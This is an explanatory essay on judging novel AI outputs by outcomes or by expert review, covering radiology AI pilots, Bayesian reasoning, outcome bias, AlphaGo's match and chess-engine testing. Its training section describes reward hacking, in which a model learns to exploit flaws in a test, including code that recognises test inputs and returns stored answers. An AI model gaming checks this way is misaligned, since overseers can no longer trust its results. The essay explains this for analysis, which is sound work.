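# Outcome evidence versus expert judgment in validating novel AI outputs

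## Two ways to judge an AI answer

AI systems now produce proofs, game moves, diagnoses, treatment rules, forecasts and policy plans that nobody had written down before. There are broadly two ways to judge whether such an answer is right. One is to try it out or run a mechanical check on it. The other is to ask an expert in the field to read it. Judging becomes difficult when the two methods disagree or when only one is available.

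In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of code, which is too much for any person to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but computers had checked it by the next day. By contrast, an AI system's plan for reforming a country's pensions might fill forty pages, which an economist could read in an afternoon. But nobody can run the country twice, once with the plan and once without it, to find out whether it works.

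*Outcome evidence* is the result of trying an output or checking it mechanically, such as a game score, a laboratory measurement, a trial result, a formal proof that the checking software accepted, or a forecast that did or did not come true. *Expert judgment* is a specialist's assessment of an output from reading it, without having seen its outcome. If a radiologist looks at an AI system's diagnosis and disagrees with it, that is expert judgment, while the pathology report on the tissue sample is outcome evidence. *Ground truth* is the fact that settles whether the output was right, if such a fact exists and someone can observe it. Outcome evidence is often only a sign of the ground truth. For example, a patient's recovery counts in favour of the treatment, but the patient might have recovered anyway.

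Tests and judges both make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* passes a wrong output, and a *false rejection* fails a right one. Breast screening gives an idea of how often trained specialists make each kind. If the output under judgment is "this scan is clear", a missed cancer is a false acceptance, and recalling a patient who doesn't have cancer is a false rejection. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) cites figures for the United States in which radiologists miss up to 12 percent of breast cancers at the first mammogram. They also recall 9 to 10 percent of patients for more imaging, and fewer than half of those recalled turn out to have cancer. One error rate alone is a poor measure of a judge or a test, because a radiologist who recalled everybody would miss nothing and still be of no use.

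### How each can go wrong

Specialists judge a new answer largely by comparing it with answers that worked before. This is sensible, but it works least well when an answer is both right and unfamiliar. One manager in the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied said that a mammogram tool's neural network used the texture of the image far more than radiologists can. If so, a radiologist who sees nothing in the image has not shown that nothing is there. But the network may instead have picked up some quirk of the scanner, in which case the radiologist is right to doubt its answer. The radiologist can't tell which is true by looking at the image for longer. Experts also disagree with one another, and even with themselves. Radiologists who estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand x-ray can give different answers for the same x-ray on different days.

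Outcomes can also mislead by chance, since a wrong diagnosis can precede a recovery and a weaker player can win a game. Selection bias is harder to spot. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) point out that most patients never have a biopsy, so a developer will struggle to get biopsy results for every case. They also describe a patient who gets worse and seeks help elsewhere, so the first clinic never sees that patient again and may count the diagnosis as a success.

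An outcome can also be accurate and measure the wrong thing. In hiring, the same article notes, developers commonly train their tools to pick out candidates who passed all their interviews, although an employer presumably cares more about how well people do the job in the years afterwards. A case from mathematics is cleaner still. In 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know a solution. GPT-5 had turned up existing research that he had missed. Nothing in the episode suggests that the solutions were wrong. The mistake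 lay in using one man's list as a measure of discovery, and it took the specialist who kept the list to say so. (AI systems have since contributed to proofs of problems that really were open, so the story is no guide to what they can do now.)

### When the ground truth is itself an opinion

"Ground truth" has a second meaning in machine learning, which causes a lot of confusion. *Position*, a paper on the term's history and use, traces it to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant measurements taken on the ground rather than readings of an image from above. Machine-learning developers use it for the labels in a data set, which are the answers they treat as correct when they train and score a model. These labels are sometimes based on a measurement, but often on an expert's opinion.

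Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, where they sat in on 31 meetings and followed the physicians who ran its sections as they decided whether to adopt five AI tools. All five came with impressive scores, usually an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cases count as diseased or healthy according to their labels, so when a label is wrong, a tool scores better by repeating the mistake than by correcting it.

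| Tool | Reported score | What the developers counted as the truth | What the hospital compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlining | 0.79 to 0.91, by region | Outlines by one of four experts, which a neuroradiologist revised | One senior neuroradiologist's outlines |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Chest x-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, by disease | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
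| Mammogram reading | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis at one year | Mostly one radiologist's reading |

None of the five tools met expectations when the hospital tried them on its own cases. The managers first blamed the tools, then began to examine the labels. Radiologists had read mammograms for one developer without the patients' earlier images, which would count as malpractice in ordinary care. For bone age and tumour outlines, the field had several standards that gave different answers. Finally, the managers examined their own readings, which they had just used to judge the tools, and found they could not say how good those were either.

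Lebovitz and colleagues summarize all five tools as relying on expert labels, but they list biopsy as the ground truth for the mammogram tool and pathology or one-year follow-up for the ultrasound tool. In their 2023 article, they describe what looks like the same mammogram tool but say that a panel of radiologists supplied the labels after looking at a single image. The accounts conflict unless the biopsies produced the labels and the panel produced the human scores that the tool had to beat.

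This affects what the pilots can show. With bone age, the hospital compared a tool that had learned from radiologists' opinions with more opinions, so a mismatch might mean only that the two groups of radiologists had trained differently. With mammograms, if the developers did use biopsies, the hospital was checking a tool built on outcomes against one radiologist's reading, which is a weaker standard. A mismatch there could just as well be the radiologist's error. One of the managers said that both the model and the radiologist were wrong in many cases.

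Expert judgment can be very reliable on gross errors even in a field where it is unreliable on fine ones. The brain tumour tool drew outlines that included half the scalp. Neuroradiologists may disagree about where a tumour ends, but none of them thinks it includes the scalp. The specialists needed no agreed standard to reject these outlines, and they were right to trust their eyes over the published score.

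The hospital then took the brain tumour and bone age tools further, partly because the managers thought so poorly of their existing methods; one said of tumour measurement that "almost anything would be an improvement". It also went ahead with chest triage, where the tool only reorders the queue and a radiologist still reads every image, so a false alarm does little harm. The two breast tools stalled. For these, biopsies and long-term records could have settled whether the tools were right, but such data are expensive and hard to get, and without them the managers could not tell what benefit would justify the risk. One hospital's decisions about tools from 2019 are weak evidence of a general pattern, but they suggest that the lack of a firm standard can make a tool easier to adopt, because nothing can then show that it does worse than the people it assists.

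### When the truth arrives

How far anyone can lean on outcomes depends first of all on when they come.

In some domains, the result is available immediately. A game of Go ends with a score, and a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, accepts or rejects a proof without a real-world test. In other domains, someone has to run a test first. For example, a pathologist examines tissue from a suspicious lesion and reports whether it is malignant. Other questions take years to settle, such as whether a candidate recommended by a hiring tool turns out to be good at the job.

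Some answers can never be checked against the truth, even with more time or money. There is presumably a fact about how the country would have fared without the pension reform, but nobody will ever observe it. In other cases, specialists have not agreed on what the truth would be, as with the edge of a brain tumour on a scan. They use several methods for different purposes, the methods give inconsistent results, and further tests do little to reduce the uncertainty.

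These differences also occur within a single profession. The hospital's radiologists dealt with both biopsies and tumour borders in the same department. The delay can also depend on the tool's answer. If it marks a lesion as malignant, the patient will probably have a biopsy, which soon reveals a false alarm. If it marks the lesion as benign, there may be no biopsy, and one of the hospital's managers estimated that it takes at least a year to discover that such a reading was wrong. For some of its ultrasound cases, the hospital used follow-up at three months. A check then will catch most of the false alarms but too few of the missed cancers, so the tool will look safer than it is.

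### Why training raises the stakes

All of this would apply to a human colleague with strange ideas, but AI developers also use the same checks and judges to train their systems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned the most. Where an automatic check exists, it can supply the reward. *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), an article in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, reported that Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way on about 80 million mathematical statements written in the language of Lean, a proof assistant that automatically verifies each logical step. Essays, advice and plans have no such check, so developers ask people to rate or compare the answers. They commonly train a second model to predict those judgments and use its predictions as the reward.

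When developers train a model on the answers that a test accepts, the model can learn to exploit the test's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of a model's attempts at a problem are correct and another 1 percent are wrong but exploit a flaw in the test. The test passes both kinds and fails everything else, so one accepted answer in eleven is wrong. That may be tolerable for a test that people use once. But if developers train the model on the accepted answers and it imitates them faithfully, about one answer in eleven will exploit the flaw, up from one in a hundred. On a harder problem, the correct attempts might be only 0.1 percent, with the same 1 percent exploiting the flaw. Then ten accepted answers in eleven are wrong, and the model mostly learns to exploit the flaw. This is called *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure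 instead of doing the intended task.

Human ratings have the same weakness, though in their case the flaw is that raters can be persuaded by answers that aren't true. Raters can also do harm by marking down a correct answer because it looks odd. The model then gives fewer answers of that kind, and the raters lose the chance to discover their mistake.

Developers also choose what to reward. *Outcome supervision* rewards the final result, such as a number that matches the answer key, while *process supervision* rewards sound steps along the way. A pupil who makes two errors that cancel out gets full marks under outcome supervision but loses marks under process supervision. Outcome supervision needs a result that arrives soon enough to train on, and it lets the model use any method that passes the check. Process supervision can work where nobody knows the final answer, but it needs someone who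 can recognise a sound step, and that person may again reject a correct step because it is unfamiliar. A proof assistant avoids this trade-off because it checks the steps mechanically. Experiments comparing the two kinds of supervision have mainly used mathematics problems with known answers.

Work like the pension plan has no answer key, and perhaps no one can follow every step of it. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully judge unaided. For example, a second AI system might list suspected errors in the plan, with the page for each, so that the economist has to judge a dozen specific objections instead of forty pages at once. The economist then relies on the second system to find the errors that matter. Nobody can directly measure how often it does so on pension plans, so researchers test such methods on questions whose answers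 they already know.

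## How much an outcome should shift an expert's verdict

Suppose an AI system proposes an odd solution to an engineering problem. Specialists reject it, but it then passes a test. How much the test result should change anyone's mind depends on how often the specialists and the test each pass bad solutions and fail good ones. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to combine the specialists' verdict with the test result.

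The rule is simplest when stated in odds. The odds that a solution is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a probability of 30 percent means odds of 3 to 7. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the solution is right than if it is wrong. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

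A ratio above 1 favours the solution, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's mind.

### A worked example

Say, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of odd solutions of this kind are right, and that experts reject 40 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones. A rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 4/9, which lowers the odds that a solution is right from 3/7 to 4/21, a probability of 16 percent. If the test passes 90 percent of right solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 18. A rejected solution that passes therefore has odds of 24/7, a probability of about 77 percent.

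The same calculation can be done by counting solutions. Out of 1,000, 300 are right and 700 are wrong. The experts reject 120 of the right ones and 630 of the wrong ones. Of those rejected solutions, the test passes 108 right ones and about 32 wrong ones, so about 77 percent of the rejected solutions that pass the test (108 out of 140) are right.

Suppose the developer ran the test 20 times on the same solution, with chance errors independent across runs, and reported only that it had passed. A wrong solution would pass at least once 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^20), and a right solution would almost certainly pass at least once. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 18 to about 1.6.

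| Evidence | Chance if right | Chance if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the solution is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 30% |
| Experts reject it | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 16% |
| It then passes its only test | 90% | 5% | 18 | 77% |
| Or it passes at least once in 20 tries | Almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 | 23% |

Repeating a test is normally a good idea, but hiding the failures does damage. If all 20 results are reported, ten or more passes would put the probability above 99 percent, and eight or fewer would put it below 1 percent. Repetition is also harmless when the check always gives the same answer for the same input, as a proof assistant does.

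If 20 *different* solutions are tried once each, and each started out as plausible as the first, any that passes is still 77 percent likely to be right, because it had only one chance to pass by luck. But a wide search usually includes many worse candidates. If only 1 in 100 candidates is right, one that passes the same test is only about 15 percent likely to be right. Anyone who hears that an AI system "found" a solution therefore needs to know how many candidates it tried and how plausible they were to begin with.

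### What it takes to overrule an expert

The false-acceptance rate matters most. A pass would still lift the example from 16 to 66 percent if the test failed half of all right solutions, but only to 26 percent if it passed half of all wrong ones. For a single pass to lift it to 95 percent, the false-acceptance rate would have to be below about 0.9 percent.

The test result outweighs the experts' rejection in this example because the experts reject so many right solutions of this odd kind, not because the arithmetic favours tests over people. If they rejected only 5 percent of the right solutions and still rejected 90 percent of the wrong ones, their rejection would exactly cancel the pass, and the probability that the solution is right would return to 30 percent.

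Real error rates are harder to obtain. A specialist's record on familiar solutions may not predict how well they judge unfamiliar ones. Likewise, a test's false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary mistakes may not hold for a model that has learned to exploit the test through reward hacking.

The error rates also have to be for the actual goal, which may differ from what the test measures. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm in American health care that used predicted costs to decide which patients most needed extra care. Black patients often cost the system considerably less than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm could forecast costs very accurately and still put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. A physician who objected to that ranking would have been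 right, however accurate the cost forecasts were.

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios assumes that the test and the experts err independently. Among wrong solutions, those the experts reject must pass the test no more often than the rest, and among right solutions, no less often. This assumption fails if the expert's complaint is about the test itself. For example, a programmer might reject some code because it recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Such code passes nearly every time even when it is wrong, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the programmer's verdict should stand.

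Agreement between an expert and a test is weaker evidence when they share the same mistakes. If the solution in the example had failed its test, and the test's errors were independent of the expert's, the chance that it was correct would fall from 16 percent to 2 percent. But if the same experts had written the answer key, so that the test failed whatever they would reject, the failure would add no information and the chance would stay at 16 percent.

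### Good decisions that end badly

Luck has a large effect on the results of many decisions. Suppose a heart operation kills 8 percent of patients when it is the right choice and 20 percent when it is a bad one. If the patient lives, the likelihood ratio in favour of the right choice is 92/80, or 1.15, which is very weak evidence. If the patient dies, the ratio is 8/20, or 0.4, which is stronger evidence, but against the choice. It would take 21 survivals in a row to provide as much evidence as the single pass in the example above.

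People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew, a tendency called *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from age 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it, and his physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the two descriptions were otherwise the same.

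Across seven such pairs, a good outcome raised ratings by 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of every case, placed far apart in the list, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understates the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

The students may still have suspected that a physician knows things a short description leaves out. So in a later experiment Baron and Hershey used gambles, and told 40 participants that a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome and that the person choosing had no further information. In one case, a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The outcome of the option he didn't take also affected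 the ratings. When he instead chose the sure $200, participants rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

These experiments used small groups of students judging imaginary people. But *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment in a preregistered study of 692 people online, and again found that outcomes affect the ratings.

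Outcomes still matter when the probabilities are unknown. The participants had every probability in front of them, so the result could add nothing, but someone judging an AI system's plan seldom has that information. A bad result is then fair evidence that the plan overlooked a risk. A run of results from similar decisions is better evidence because it helps to reveal the probabilities, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps to reveal how many are red. The smaller the advantage, the longer the run has to be, whether the results come from operations or games of Go.

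### When an expert's doubt deserves weight

If a single outcome is often weak evidence, how far it should shift a verdict depends heavily on how good the expert is. The psychologists Gary Klein, who had studied the successes of experienced professionals such as fire commanders, and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career on errors in intuitive judgment, expected to disagree about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

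Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. When researchers went through particular incidents with them, the nurses identified cues that were not yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock pickers fail the first condition because share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them.

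Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. He must have been very confident, but a person's confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to look at the environment and the expert's history in it, and to give little weight to how sure the expert feels.

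An expert may also be skilled at only part of a job. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an expert who is excellent on ordinary cases may have had no practice with cases like a strange new AI output. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, so a specialist who calls an AI system's solution bizarre is probably right about that. But the specialist can only have learned whether bizarre solutions in that field tend to be wrong by seeing how earlier ones turned out.

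An explanation can sometimes help experts see the merit of an answer they would not have found themselves. Kahneman and Klein note that chess grandmasters could see the point of a pattern that only Fischer or Kasparov had found, once someone led them through it. If an expert still objects after seeing the full reasoning, that objection deserves more weight than a first reaction to an unfamiliar answer.

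### Clinicians against equations

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with simple formulas for decades. They call a prediction clinical when a professional forms an opinion from the facts of a case, and mechanical when someone puts those facts into an equation or a fixed rule. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two, on matters such as academic success and whether patients would relapse, and found the mechanical predictions more accurate in almost every one.

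*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein counted 63 of these studies in which the mechanical method did better, 8 in which the clinicians did better, and 65, nearly half, in which there was no difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods modestly more accurate.

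Much of statistical formulas' advantage over experts seems to come from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment by L. R. Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments and then tested both on new cases. The equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Such an equation contains no knowledge that the clinician lacks, so its only advantage is that it weighs the scores the same way every time.

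Defenders of clinical judgment correctly point out that experts often see facts missing from the data, but in Meehl's studies the clinicians usually had more information than the equations used and still did worse. The defense is stronger when the missing fact is important and clear. At a child-abuse hotline, for instance, the staff hear the call, while the county's algorithm uses only administrative records. If the caller describes a child in immediate danger, a low score from the algorithm doesn't justify waiting.

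These studies also offer limited guidance on novel outputs because they compare methods over many similar cases, with measurable results and past data for building the equation. Kahneman and Klein list further requirements for relying on an algorithm, including stable conditions and confidence that it uses the right variables. A loan application can meet all of these requirements, but an AI system's plan for pension reform has no body of similar cases behind it, so the success of equations elsewhere is a weak reason to prefer the plan to an economist's opinion.

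### When the outcome misses part of the goal

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to combine expert decisions with outcomes at the same child-abuse hotline. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The county gives them an algorithm's estimate of the probability that an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. Removal is a serious and fairly noise-free outcome, so it is a usable label. But for many children at risk, helping the family is better than removal, and an algorithm trained only on removals can rank their cases too low.

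De-Arteaga and colleagues used 46,544 reports from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its algorithm. They wanted to learn from the call workers where the workers agreed, and from the outcome everywhere else. Only one worker had handled each call, so they couldn't measure agreement directly. Instead, they trained a model to predict the workers' decisions from the records and selected the cases it predicted with at least 95 percent confidence.

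A confident prediction might reflect the habits of one person on the night shift, because workers on different shifts get different kinds of calls. So De-Arteaga and colleagues also estimated how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They kept the cases where no single worker or small group largely determined the result. For those cases, they used the workers' decision as the label. For all the others, they used whether the child left home within two years of the call.

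The researchers checked the result against two facts left out of every model's training data, which were whether the visiting social worker found the report to be substantiated and whether the agency offered the family services. The model trained only on removals did not rank such cases near the top. A model trained only on the call workers' decisions did much better on them but clearly worse on removals. The combined model did considerably better on these cases than the removals-only model and was as accurate on removals. But child-welfare staff decided both substantiation and services, so part of the gain may reflect a view that call workers and social workers share.

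The method improves on the outcome label only if, where experts agree, their decisions match the real goal more often than the outcome does. Agreement doesn't guarantee this. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this risk using emergency-room records and 20 simulated experts who picked out patients needing priority care. The outcome label was hospital admission, which missed some patients who needed priority because of their age or pain. A model trained on admissions alone had an AUC of about 0.80. Training on the combined labels raised it to 0.86, even when the experts made many mistakes in the cases they disagreed on. The AUC was still 0.81 when every expert wrongly turned away 80 percent of women, but it fell to 0.60 when all 20 turned away every woman, because their shared bias entered the combined labels.

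Experts' decisions alone can't show whether they share an insight or a prejudice. As a rough warning sign, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest looking at how much the combined labels change the rate at which the model selects each group. In the case where all the experts rejected every woman, women's rate fell by 59 percentage points relative to men's, compared with 10 to 21 points in the milder cases. A large shift needs an explanation from someone who knows the field, but it may be justified, as it would be if experts corrected the cost-based ranking of Black patients.

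The method also captures only the expertise that shows up in the records. If a worker's decision depended on what the caller said, the model could not have predicted it with confidence, so the case would fall outside the agreed set and keep its outcome label. A person still has to supply that information when the call comes in.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions also suggest caution when workers agree that a call can be dismissed. A dismissed call, like a lesion that nobody biopsies, produces no result, so all the workers may go on wrongly dismissing the same type of call. Their agreement to dismiss has therefore been tested against the facts much less than their agreement to investigate. Users of the method can allow for this by copying only the experts' decisions to investigate.

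## What match results prove about an AI's game strategy

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo won 4–1. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Google, 2016) called the win a milestone that came a decade earlier than many people had predicted.

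The 4–1 score alone was weak evidence that AlphaGo was the better player. If the two players had been equal, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five games 19 percent of the time (6 of the 32 possible sequences of wins and losses). Even a true win rate of 80 percent, which fits the score best, makes a 4–1 result only 2.6 times as probable as it is between equals. No result of a five-game match can be significant at the usual 5 percent level, because one of two equal players will win all five games about 6 percent of the time.

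AlphaGo had also beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. An equal player would do that 3 percent of the time, but Fan Hui was a much weaker player than Lee. Professionals could also study the games, which contain far more information than the score does. However, Google's account of the fifth game against Lee describes commentators who changed their minds about who was ahead until very near the end. Other programs later played longer runs of games against professionals. ELF OpenGo, for example, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). An equal player would do that about once in a million attempts.

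### A strong player and a good move

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was the most famous moment of the match. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind now calls the move decisive because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui as saying that no experienced human would have played it. AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

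The match result is direct evidence that AlphaGo is a strong player, but its win in the second game is very weak evidence that move 37 was better than the move a professional would have made in the same position. AlphaGo made about a hundred moves in that game, and the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. A strong player can also win despite a bad move. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an early move that, by Google's account, looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game too, so a win alone can't show whether a particular move was brilliant or a blunder.

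The one-in-ten-thousand figure doesn't help show that the move was decisive either. According to Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning*, the forecast odds were the same for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him his only victory. The figure measures how unusual a move is for a human, and a terrible move would also be very unusual. The stone's later usefulness is slightly better evidence, but some stones turn out to be well placed in any long game. To show that the move was decisive, somebody would have to find out how the game tends to go after the ordinary move.

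AlphaGo's strength gives some reason to trust its odd moves. If most moves that professionals dislike turn out well when a program this strong plays them, the next one probably will too. But nobody could work out that proportion from five games, and the final score did not prove that a specialist who doubted move 37 in 2016 was wrong.

### How many games it takes

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers commonly want 80 percent power and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions. If one player's true win rate is 50 percent plus *d*, and there are no draws, the number of games they need is roughly

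games = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 1.96 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms, the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single game between equal players. Since *d* is squared, halving the advantage quadruples the number of games needed. It takes about 780 games to tell a 55 percent win rate from 50 percent, and about 19,600 to tell 51 percent from 50 percent.

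Chess and Go players usually express such differences as Elo ratings. If one player is rated *D* points higher than the other, that player's predicted average score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A 400-point lead gives a predicted score of about 91 percent. The differences that matter between good programs are much smaller.

| True win rate | Elo lead | Games needed | Games needed if the advantage arises in 1 game in 20 |
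|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 195 | 78,000 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 310,000 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 2 million |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 7.8 million |

### How Stockfish developers accept a change

Most improvements to chess programs are worth only a few Elo points, so detecting them takes many games. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test proposed changes on Fishtest, a system that spreads the games over volunteers' computers. They use a form of the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), in which the new version plays the old one until the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the change.

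The test compares two hypotheses about the new version's win rate. In a simplified example with no draws, the first hypothesis is 50 percent and the second is 55 percent. A win is 1.1 times as probable under the second hypothesis, so each win multiplies the running likelihood ratio by 1.1. Each loss multiplies it by 0.9. If the developers allow a 5 percent risk of each kind of error, they accept the change when the ratio reaches 19 (95/5) and reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, so the stopping bounds usually appear as +2.94 and −2.94.

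When one of the two hypotheses is true, this test stops after about 530 games on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 1,080. The bounds also account for checking the score after every game. A developer who instead ran an ordinary significance test after each game and stopped at the first good result would accept many useless changes.

Real hypotheses are much closer together. A simulator on GitHub that follows Fishtest's method gives 0 and 2 Elo as realistic values, and a lead of 2 Elo is an average score of only 50.3 percent. With no draws, the test would take about 160,000 games on average. If 80 percent of the games are draws, it takes about 32,000 at the same average score, or about 52,000 if the true lead is 1 Elo, halfway between the hypotheses. Large differences take far fewer games to detect. In a forum thread, a programmer described testing the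 chess program Komodo, looking eight half-moves ahead, against a copy that looked seven ahead. With hypotheses of −1.5 and +4.5, the test stopped after 273 games, at 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws. The programmer thought this was far too slow for such a lopsided score. Linscott, in *sprt and margin of error*, replied that Fishtest's settings are meant for small improvements, and that a tester who expects a gain of 60 or 70 Elo would probably choose different settings.

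Draws make results less noisy because a drawn game moves the average score much less than a win or a loss does. This is why the 80 percent draw rate so sharply reduces the number of games needed. But a high draw rate usually shrinks the better version's lead too. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the developers therefore state their hypotheses in "normalized Elo", so that the expected length of a test depends only on the hypotheses and not on the draw rate or the choice of openings.

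Openings also add noise. Testers start games from a varied set of opening positions, many of which favour one side. They can correct for this by playing each opening twice with the colours swapped and treating the two games as one result, with five possible values from two losses to two wins. If White always wins from an opening, each version wins once and the pair is tied. Laskos (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, found that pairing lowered the variance by 12 percent with an ordinary set of openings and by 9 percent with a more balanced set, which reduces the number of games needed by the same percentages.

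### When the strategy rarely comes up

All of these figures are for whole players or whole versions of a program. A dispute between an AI system and an expert is usually about one strategy, which may arise in only a small fraction of games. If a strategy arises in one game in 20 and raises the win rate in those games from 50 to 55 percent, the win rate over all games rises to only 50.25 percent. The advantage is 20 times smaller, so the test needs 400 times as many games, or about 310,000 instead of 780. Roughly 295,000 of those games don't involve the strategy and only add noise. In general, testing a strategy that arises in a fraction *f* of games takes about 1/f² times as many games.

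Poker players traditionally consider it a mistake to "donk bet", which means to open a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, donk bets far more often than professionals do. Pluribus played 10,000 hands against a pool of professionals and came out ahead after a correction for luck, but the result was only just significant for the program as a whole. It can't show whether donk betting contributed to the profit or was a mistake that the rest of the program's play made up for.

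Pluribus's training is better evidence on this point. The program learned by playing against copies of itself, and after each simulated hand it estimated how much more or less it would have won with each of the other available actions. Its tendency to donk bet comes from a huge number of these direct comparisons. The same process led Pluribus to give up "limping" (calling the forced bet instead of folding or raising) in nearly every position, as experts recommend. But the comparisons took place in a simplified version of the game and against copies of Pluribus, so they don't establish that donk betting is right against people.

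### Testing the move instead of the player

The most direct way to avoid dilution is to start every game from the disputed position, with the AI system's move played in half of the games and the expert's preferred move in the other half. If the true win rates are 55 and 50 percent, about 1,560 games with each move are enough to detect the difference, however rarely the position comes up in ordinary play. For move 37, this would mean setting up the board as it stood after move 36 and playing on from there a few thousand times.

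The result depends on who plays the rest of the game. A move that is excellent for a program may be poor for a person who can't follow it up. If copies of one program play both sides, a move may look good only because both copies miss the reply that refutes it.

Backgammon players settle arguments over moves with a *rollout*. A program plays the position out to the end many times after each candidate move, with new dice rolls each time, and compares the average results. It can also use the same sequence of rolls for both candidates, so that a lucky sequence helps both. Mistakes in the program's later play also partly cancel out, unless one move tends to lead to positions the program handles badly.

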